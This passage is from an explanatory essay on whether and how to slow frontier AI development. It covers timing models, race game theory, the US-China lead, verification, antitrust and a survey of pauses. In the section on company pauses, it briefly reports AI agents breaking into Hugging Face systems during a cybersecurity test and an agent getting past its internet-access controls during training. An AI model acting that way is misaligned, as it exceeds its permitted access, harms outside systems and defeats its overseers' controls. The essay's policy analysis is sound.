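where m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. When the risk falls by 10% a year, this gives 19% with his death rate but only 6% with the real one. Today's population would die at a somewhat higher rate as it aged, perhaps 0.9% a year after a decade. With that correction, the best wait from a starting risk of 20% is between nine and ten years instead of eight months. At a starting risk of 5%, the formula still favours launching at once.

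Other assumptions matter less. If people care less about years in the distant future, they should wait longer to launch superintelligence, because 1,400 years of life is worth less to them. They should launch sooner if life afterwards would be much better than life now.

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a third model, which separates the years before the technology exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He assumes that safety work goes fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers can then study the real system. In one version, the remaining risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the model, it is often best to speed up the earlier years too, if possible,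 so that the period of fast safety progress starts sooner.

Bostrom made up these rates too, and the advice depends on them. The advice also assumes that a finished system is fairly safe until its developer deploys it. If a system can cause a disaster while the company studies it, or while it helps to build its successor, much of the danger comes before the pause can help. METR's finding that unreleased models inside Anthropic were speeding up the company's research makes this a practical worry. Bostrom's model of safety tests is more convincing, because it replaces a fixed launch date with a rule to wait until the tests go well. In one modelled case, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. The rule works only if the company's leaders are willing to act on bad results.

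Readers have objected more to Bostrom's values than to his numbers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he counts only people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting approach. One commenter points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it would be one part of a more plausible view. Another commenter defends the focus on living people, arguing that voters and parents mostly behave as though they care far more about the living than about distant descendants.

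The threshold depends heavily on values. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival weighs the fall in AI risk against the other extinction risks people run while they wait, and leaves out ordinary deaths. If those other risks were 0.1% a year, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut AI risk by just over 0.1 percentage points. The person-affecting calculation requires a cut of up to 0.75 points. Binder (2021) studies a similar trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Going ahead can therefore be justified on either view before the risk reaches zero.

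### Is pausing AI like pausing electricity?

Some opponents of a pause say that stopping AI today would be like stopping electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most later ones depended on it. If AI can replace human labour, then in simple growth models the economy could grow ten times as fast, and nearly all improvements in living standards would then come from AI. On this view, people can't claim to favour technology in general while making an exception for AI.

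A permanent ban could deprive future generations of a great deal, as the comparison implies. But the comparison is a much weaker argument against a temporary pause on training stronger models, because people could keep using existing models. Firms have barely begun to adapt to them, so growth could speed up during the pause. The equivalent in 1880 would have been to stop work on bigger generators while people went on wiring houses. Defenders of the comparison answer that many proposals would work by limiting AI chips, which would also slow robotics and other useful work. That is a good reason to design the limits narrowly.

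Jones's model gives a rough estimate of how much a pause must reduce the risk of extinction to justify the lost growth. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, and a pause postpones this by one year. With his other figures and γ at 2, the pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points. With γ at 1, the threshold is about 0.7 points. So a fairly small gain in safety could justify a year's delay, even if AI becomes the source of almost all growth.

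Electricity also killed people, but others could learn from those deaths. When early wiring caused fires, insurers and engineers wrote safety codes that made later buildings safer. No single fault could have killed everyone. Some people who compare AI to electricity deny that this difference makes AI special. They argue that farming destroyed the world of the hunter-gatherers, that few people now regret it, and that a future shaped by AI could be just as valuable even if humans no longer ran it. But many hunter-gatherers lost their land or their lives to people who wanted the change. They would have had no reason to agree to it just because others gained afterwards, and people today can still refuse the change to AI.

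### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI to electricity. They don't expect its effects to be small, but they do expect them to come more slowly. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps, and that the last usually takes decades. Companies, regulators and courts would therefore have time to find problems and respond, as they did with earlier technologies.

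Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to drastic limits. Resilience means being able to contain the damage and recover when something goes wrong, for example through better computer security and rules for reporting accidents. They think restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments could make things worse by giving them great power, leaving everyone exposed to the same faults, and keeping useful tools from people who defend against attacks. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, society would have accepted these harms to avoid a disaster that was never likely.

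The evidence on adoption mostly supports them so far, since many firms use AI but few have reorganised around it. Their argument is weaker for AI development itself. A hospital has to buy a system, train its staff and satisfy a regulator, but an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research the day it finishes training. Slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection against accidents inside the company, or against a criminal group that needs only one copy of a model.

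Resilience also helps only if people survive to recover, which is the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of extinction, so a government that acts on such estimates could justify almost any restriction. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents a figure such as 5% as a measurement, but the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is low. Governments could also build resilience while slowing the most dangerous work, which would give hospitals, banks and software companies longer to strengthen their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is much stronger against permanent controls that concentrate power than against short delays tied to safety tests.

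### Paying to wait and learn

Waiting can be better even when going ahead seems worthwhile. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for development that destroys a natural area. Once people build, they can't restore the land, but if they wait, they can still build later and may know more by then. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of being able to use that knowledge.

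Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being safe, which would be worth 100, and a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of 500. Going ahead now is worth 90 − 50 = 40 on average. Waiting a year costs 5 if the technology is safe, because people get the benefit later. Whether it is worth waiting depends on what they learn and whether they could undo a mistake:

| Case | Go ahead now | Wait a year |
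|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss, tests always reveal danger | 40 | 85.5 |
| Permanent loss, tests reveal danger half the time | 40 | 60.5 |
| Permanent loss, nobody learns anything | 40 | 35.5 |
| Mistake costs only 20 to undo, tests always reveal danger | 88 | 85.5 |

If the loss is permanent, waiting for tests is better as long as they reveal more than about 9% of dangerous systems. If people can easily undo a mistake, they should go ahead and learn from experience, even if perfect tests are available. That favours quick adoption of AI for drafting letters and more patience with systems that could do permanent damage. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that delaying adoption can be the best policy when a technology brings large benefits and partly irreversible harm.

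Critics can answer that waiting also does irreversible harm, because people who die during a delay can't benefit from a later cure. They also doubt that people learn much by waiting, since researchers may learn about advanced AI mainly by studying it. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may also make people less willing to pause when it matters. He adds that a short pause could turn into a permanent ban, because officials might decide each year that this isn't the year to take the risk.

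These are good reasons to time a pause carefully and to state in advance which test results would end it, but they don't make the two kinds of harm equal. A later government can lift a ban that has lasted too long, though that won't help the people who died in the meantime, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. Waiting is therefore most valuable when a system is close to being dangerous, researchers have something to test, and whoever is in charge will act on the results. Whether rivals would also wait is a separate problem.

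### Who gains and who bears the risk

Averages over 8.2 billion people hide large differences in the risk of death. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a 10-year-old has about a 0.01% chance. Suppose AI would prevent all such deaths, and both people care only about their own survival. The 80-year-old should accept delaying AI by a year only if that cuts the risk of extinction by more than 5 percentage points, while the 10-year-old should accept it if the cut is more than 0.01 points. In practice, many grandparents would put their grandchildren first, though Bostrom notes that younger people also want their parents to live.

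Bostrom and Jones both conclude that poor people have more reason than rich ones to accept the gamble. Jones argues that extra income improves a poor person's life much more. Bostrom adds that the poor tend to die sooner and have less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch. This assumes that the benefits would reach them. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, most of them from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. AI could help by making care cheaper, but a new cure would do little for a child whose family can't get existing treatments. For such families f may be low for many years, although they would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else.

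The companies that build AI have the clearest reason to go too fast. Suppose launching a model early earns a company $100 billion and adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, that risk costs the 340 million people in the United States alone

340 million × $10 million × 0.0001 = $340 billion

The company's owners and staff bear only a tiny part of this loss, so they may profit from a launch that leaves the country much worse off. Jones thinks the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Better safety methods alone might not solve the problem. Binder warns that developers who care only about their own survival will accept more risk than is good for humanity, so safer methods may lead them to launch when they otherwise wouldn't.

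Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient with heart disease can hear the odds and refuse the operation, even if the surgeon thinks she is wrong. Bostrom says his analysis is meant to inform the choice, whoever makes it. But if a company launches a system that could kill everyone, it makes the choice for 80-year-olds and children alike, and neither can refuse.

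## Why it is hard for one company or country to slow down alone

A developer that slows down to make its AI safer loses sales and staff, while everyone shares the benefit. If its rivals carry on, a less careful company may produce the dangerous system just as soon. The translation agencies that undercut one another with AI mainly hurt themselves, but a race between AI developers can also harm people who take no part in it.

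### Two ways to describe the race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each cell below gives A's payoff followed by B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down, and higher numbers mean better outcomes. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although if both slowed, each would get 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking it.

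A different set of payoffs gives a more hopeful result:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to run after a hare. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing gives A an average payoff of 4p and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above two-thirds. Two developers who would both prefer to slow down will still race if each puts the other's chance of slowing at 60%.

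Inspections can change the result in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a racing developer with probability v and impose a penalty F. Racing against a slow rival then pays 4 − vF, so both developers will keep to a slowdown if

4 − vF < 3, or vF > 1

The penalty has to exceed 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and it has to exceed 20, five times the prize for winning, if the chance is 5%. In the stag hunt, inspections help even without a penalty, because they give each developer reason to believe the other is slowing.

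People who want the United States to race usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out that argument and reject it because they think racing makes disasters more likely, brings smaller gains than its supporters expect and encourages the rival to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that other critics of racing call the situation a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. President Trump seems to accept neither description. He has called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, and someone who believes that sees nothing to gain from a joint slowdown.

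A prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt if a disaster would hurt both developers, whoever caused it. Suppose the payoffs are those in the first table, but each developer also bears an expected loss of 1.5 if one of them races and 2 if both do. Racing alone then yields 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than the 3 from slowing together. But if the other developer races, slowing yields 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, while racing yields 1 − 2 = −1. The danger makes a joint slowdown stable but doesn't make it worthwhile to slow alone, so the head of an AI company can warn of disaster and keep building without contradicting themselves.

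Developers who trust their own safety work have a further reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the extra gain from getting there first at

D(π_self − π_rival)

where D is the damage from a disaster and each π is the chance that a developer's AI is safe. If D is 100, and a company gives its own AI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 80%, the company gains 10 by winning, on top of any profit. Every company can believe this about itself, though they can't all be right.

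Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices, and denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, new recruits tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practice won them over, and those companies then take more interest in it. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also pushes others to race by racing itself. If Amodei is right, careful companies get some reward for acting alone, but rivals are more likely to copy a safety practice that is easy to adopt than to give up months of progress.

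### How the number of rivals affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race between any number of teams. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Because safety slows a team down, the team with the highest c − s wins. If the winner's AI doesn't cause a disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If it does, everyone gets 0.

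Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ on average, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore only be as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead but e = 0.4, the chance falls to 50%.

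Extra competitors increase the danger because they usually narrow the gap between the best two teams. The table gives the average chance of disaster when e is 1 and each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and his colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing how close rivals are can give teams more reason to cut safety. A leader that knows a rival is close behind knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Without that information, a team can expect to gain less from cutting safety, because it may already be far ahead or too far behind to win.

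These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single prize and every bit of safety slows a team down, whereas real companies can sell many products and some customers pay for reliability. An experiment does support the idea that close competition leads to risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a simplified race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind, in which a company moves forward 1 step a round if it develops safely and 1.5 steps if it doesn't. Each unsafe step adds to the chance of a setback, but only the winner faces it, so a company that is behind has little to lose by taking the risk.

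Given the finding on information, inspectors could make the race worse by publishing how capable each company's unreleased models are. They could instead report only whether each company has kept to the limit. Complete secrecy isn't a solution either, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it makes public debate about the risks harder.

### How much lead there is to spend

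Amodei applies a similar rule to countries. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries. American companies have little lead over one another. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier, so if one slows down, a close rival is ready to overtake it.

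Estimates of the American lead over China in AI are fairly consistent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), the US Commerce Department put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives a range of six to nine months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months.

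Most Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains. So the gap is also a rough guide to how soon anyone can run a model as good as today's best, whatever the leading companies agree to.

If China kept up its present pace, the United States would lose a seven-month lead in seven months by pausing completely, or in fourteen by halving its pace. ChinaTalk argues that the lead would last longer because Chinese companies would slow down too. America's top companies have about 16 times as much computing power as China's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If American companies stopped producing better models,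 Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy from them.

A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth just over three months, so American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose a little under half of a seven-month lead. But the evidence on distillation is scarce, and estimates of the American advantage in computing vary. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one, and Freedom Frequency at about seven to one. These estimates suggest that the United States could slow down for a few months and keep its lead, but they don't show that it could do so for several years.

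A larger lead might not make Americans more willing to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be, nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that current policy implies "the larger, the better". Some companies also benefit from the fear of falling behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China.

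The attempt to keep the lead also makes it harder to gain China's trust. Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping advanced chips from China. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that in September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". The state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. In a stag hunt, a Chinese government that believes this has little reason to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a model in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the laggard stop sprinting, but cutting off its chips does not.

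Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence. If he is right, China would give up less by agreeing to limits on the most advanced models. But its army and security services also want better AI, and its goals could change if artificial general intelligence seemed close.

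The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, and talking regularly may build some trust, but neither government would learn from the hotline what the other is training.

### What inspectors could check

To check compliance with a slowdown, governments would first need to know where the advanced chips are. Because a few factories make nearly all of them, a registry could record each chip's first buyer, and owners would then report any resale. A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending the chip a coded signal. If the correct reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. At a hearing of the U.S. Congress (2025), one lawmaker promoted the Chip Security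 Act, a bill that would require location checks. The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, but a slowdown agreement could use the same technology.

Governments would also have to monitor large data centres. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so satellite images and electricity records can reveal that it exists, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

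Inspectors would therefore have to go inside data centers and examine the records of what the chips had run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants outside evaluators to work permanently within each AI company, as supervisors do in some banks, and calls this the key to verifying any slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would find it much harder to get such access to companies in the other country, because each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing secrets.

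Cold War governments mostly agreed to limit weapons activity they could observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. Amodei offers SALT as a model for limiting how fast AI systems improve their successors, but The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of improvement from outside. An expert told CNA that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties. Limits on chips and data centres are easier to verify than limits on what models can do, but developers can find ways around them.

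Developers could get around a treaty's limit on training chips by using better algorithms. Suppose the limit is 10,000 chips and methods improve threefold every year, the low end of the range that Barnett cites. After five years, 10,000 chips could do what 2.4 million do now. To keep models at the same level of ability, the treaty would have to lower its limit to about 41 chips. Developers could also replace one large training run with many smaller ones that each improve an existing model. Inspectors could add these runs together only if they could trace the model's whole history.

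A giant training run would probably be detected, but a few researchers testing a new method probably wouldn't be, so the penalty for secret research would have to be far larger to deter it. Governments can fine companies or close them, but they have less power over one another. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that if Washington puts more pressure on China, Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. The threat of a penalty is less credible when the penalty would also hurt the country imposing it.

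### Would a ban need a surveillance state?

At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). The worry is reasonable. Training an AI model takes only chips, data and code, so a government that wanted to be certain nobody was training one would have to watch many private computers.

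Hendrycks asked for much less than that. His pause would exempt narrow models, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

Supporters of a treaty also answer that governments would need to monitor chips rather than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that governments monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Such a cluster costs about half a million dollars, so very few private individuals own one, and most people would notice the treaty no more than they notice controls on uranium.

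This is a good answer for a pause of a few years on the largest training runs. It is less convincing for a permanent ban, because better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs. For this reason, the institute's proposal would also restrict research into better training methods, and governments could enforce that only by looking at what researchers write and discuss. Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts and the more research it covers.

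### When rivals agree to slow down

American companies could agree to slow down without waiting for a treaty, but that might break the law. US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to improve their products more slowly could easily count as one. In 1969, the US government sued the country's main carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. An agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

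*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside AI companies that working together could attract antitrust regulators. It quotes Anthropic asking for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Sharing safety test results probably carries less legal risk than agreeing on release dates or a maximum level of ability, because it leaves companies free to compete and doesn't limit what customers can buy. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", and The New Indian Express reports that he wants an antitrust waiver for them.

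Critics suspect that the companies want to escape competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and other established companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply with the rules. This could be true even if the danger is real. If companies set their own speed limit, they could choose one that protected their profits, and they could sell each model for longer before paying for the next. It would be safer for a public authority to set the limit, publish its reasons and apply the rules only to developers near the frontier. Companies can lawfully lobby together for a law that does this.

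A law would also cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports Amodei's view that only legislation can make everyone comply, because a single company can break a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind, but they also want companies and countries to keep competing, partly so that none of them gains too much power. An American law could penalize companies that break the rules, which a voluntary agreement does not, but it could only penalize those within its reach. Congress would still have to decide how much of the lead over China to give up.

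## Pauses, speed limits and other restraints proposed or tried since 2023

Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. The pauses AI companies have carried out so far were voluntary, and the companies could lift them when they chose. Campaigners, executives and politicians have proposed stronger measures, and some governments have passed limits on how people may use AI.

| Measure | What it stops | What triggers it | Who decides | What ends it |
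|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediate start | AI companies, or governments if companies don't act | At least six months pass |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Immediate start | Governments | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Hendrycks's pause, November 2026 | The biggest training runs | Immediate start | Governments | No stated end |
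| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | A break-in by its agents, and signs of dangerous hacking ability | OpenAI | Two weeks, or longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent evading its internet controls | OpenAI | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | The main training of its next model | Anthropic's own judgement | Anthropic | January 2027, if Anthropic is satisfied |
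| Amodei's proposed wait | Using a much more capable model to improve the next | Completion of the model | Congress, and an agency that could extend the wait | 60 to 90 days pass |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Using a new frontier model to improve the next | Completion of the model | Anthropic | 14 days pass |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Development beyond an agreed level of ability | A model reaching that level | Undecided | Proof of adequate safeguards |
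| EU oversight duty | High-risk AI that people can't properly oversee | Sale or use in a listed field | EU lawmakers | No planned end |
| California's rule | Firing decisions by AI alone | A decision to fire someone | State lawmakers | No planned end |

### Calls to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted companies to use the six months to write shared safety rules, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop quickly.

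No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Governments did start to give AI safety more attention. Britain hosted the first international summit on it in November 2023, but it is hard to say how much the letter contributed to that.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do. Models were then too weak to seriously deceive people or attack computers, so studying those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are very different, and that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He is probably right about alignment research, but governments could also have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors and pass laws, which takes years and doesn't require a capable model.

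In October 2025, the same institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton. The ban would have no fixed end date, so companies couldn't wait it out as they could a six-month pause. They could keep improving less capable AI, but nobody knows how to tell in advance which training run would produce superintelligence.

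A bill from two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, contains a similar ban. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that a summary of the bill defines AI as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or could overpower people. A court would have to decide which people the AI must match, and at which tasks. Max Hodak, who objected to Hendrycks's pause, said on the same DealBook panel that today's models already count as artificial general intelligence. Someone who agrees with him might think that several companies are already close to breaking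 the proposed law.

Hendrycks would avoid this problem by limiting the size of training runs instead of the ability of the finished model. Constantin reports that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but says that AI companies blocked them for years and that "a more blunt intervention" is now necessary. During his pause, companies could make their models more reliable, close the loopholes that let users get round safeguards, and help secure critical infrastructure. This is a better answer than the 2023 letter gave to Amodei's question about what to do with the time. But Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause, and unless a law sets the conditions for ending it, companies would have no target to work towards and opponents could fairly call it a ban.

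### Pauses that companies carried out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past the controls on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot.

OpenAI slowed down after each incident. Business Standard reports that in August OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls "critical". According to *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes.) OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

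The September pause went further and covered all training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models. The company said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It must have resumed at least some of this work by 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and on 30 November it wrote about the pause in the past tense. OpenAI had set no public test for ending the pause, so outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

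The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are moving.

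Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a long time. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up almost half of it. But the finished model may arrive less than six weeks late, because small-scale research continues and researchers can use the time to plan a better training run.

Sceptics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, points out that the company had already disclosed in October, in its share-sale prospectus, a delay of more than a month. But the prospectus attributed the delay to protecting model weights, which is one of the reasons Amodei gives, so the earlier disclosure doesn't contradict him. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have been ready to start in November.

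In February, Anthropic had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first published in 2023 and committed it to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nine months later it delayed a major training run anyway, which shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise. But a promise matters most when the company has strong reasons to break it, such as when a rival is about to overtake it. The new policy makes an exception for that case, and a company with no binding promise could also choose not to pause.

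Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed it couldn't build AI safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover this, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did. A company could answer this objection by stating in advance which test results would make it stop. The old pledge came closer to this than Amodei's new assurance does.

### Limits on speed

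A speed limit lets companies keep developing AI, but more slowly than they could. OpenAI suggested one in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), two months after the open letter. It wrote that companies could agree to limit how much the ability of the best models grows each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement. OpenAI didn't say how to measure that growth.

Amodei returned to the idea in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to advance much faster by helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over large parts of the internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators within each company, setting common limits for companies in democratic countries, and trying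 to agree on limits with China.

His November essay turns this into five principles for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. As Mynavi News explains them:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before they start training it, use it internally or release it, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government body or a licensed outsider would test models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
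3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would get access close to that of an employee.
4. **A waiting period.** A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
5. **Safety standards that rise with ability.** The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

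Amodei wants a waiting period before each new model helps to build another, to give researchers time to study it and to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, calls experimental. The company can still use the new model for safety and security research during those two weeks.

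A rough calculation shows how much a wait would slow a company down. Suppose its next model takes 180 days of research with the help of its current one, and a newly finished model would make that research k times as fast. If the company has to keep using the old model for the first w days, the next model takes

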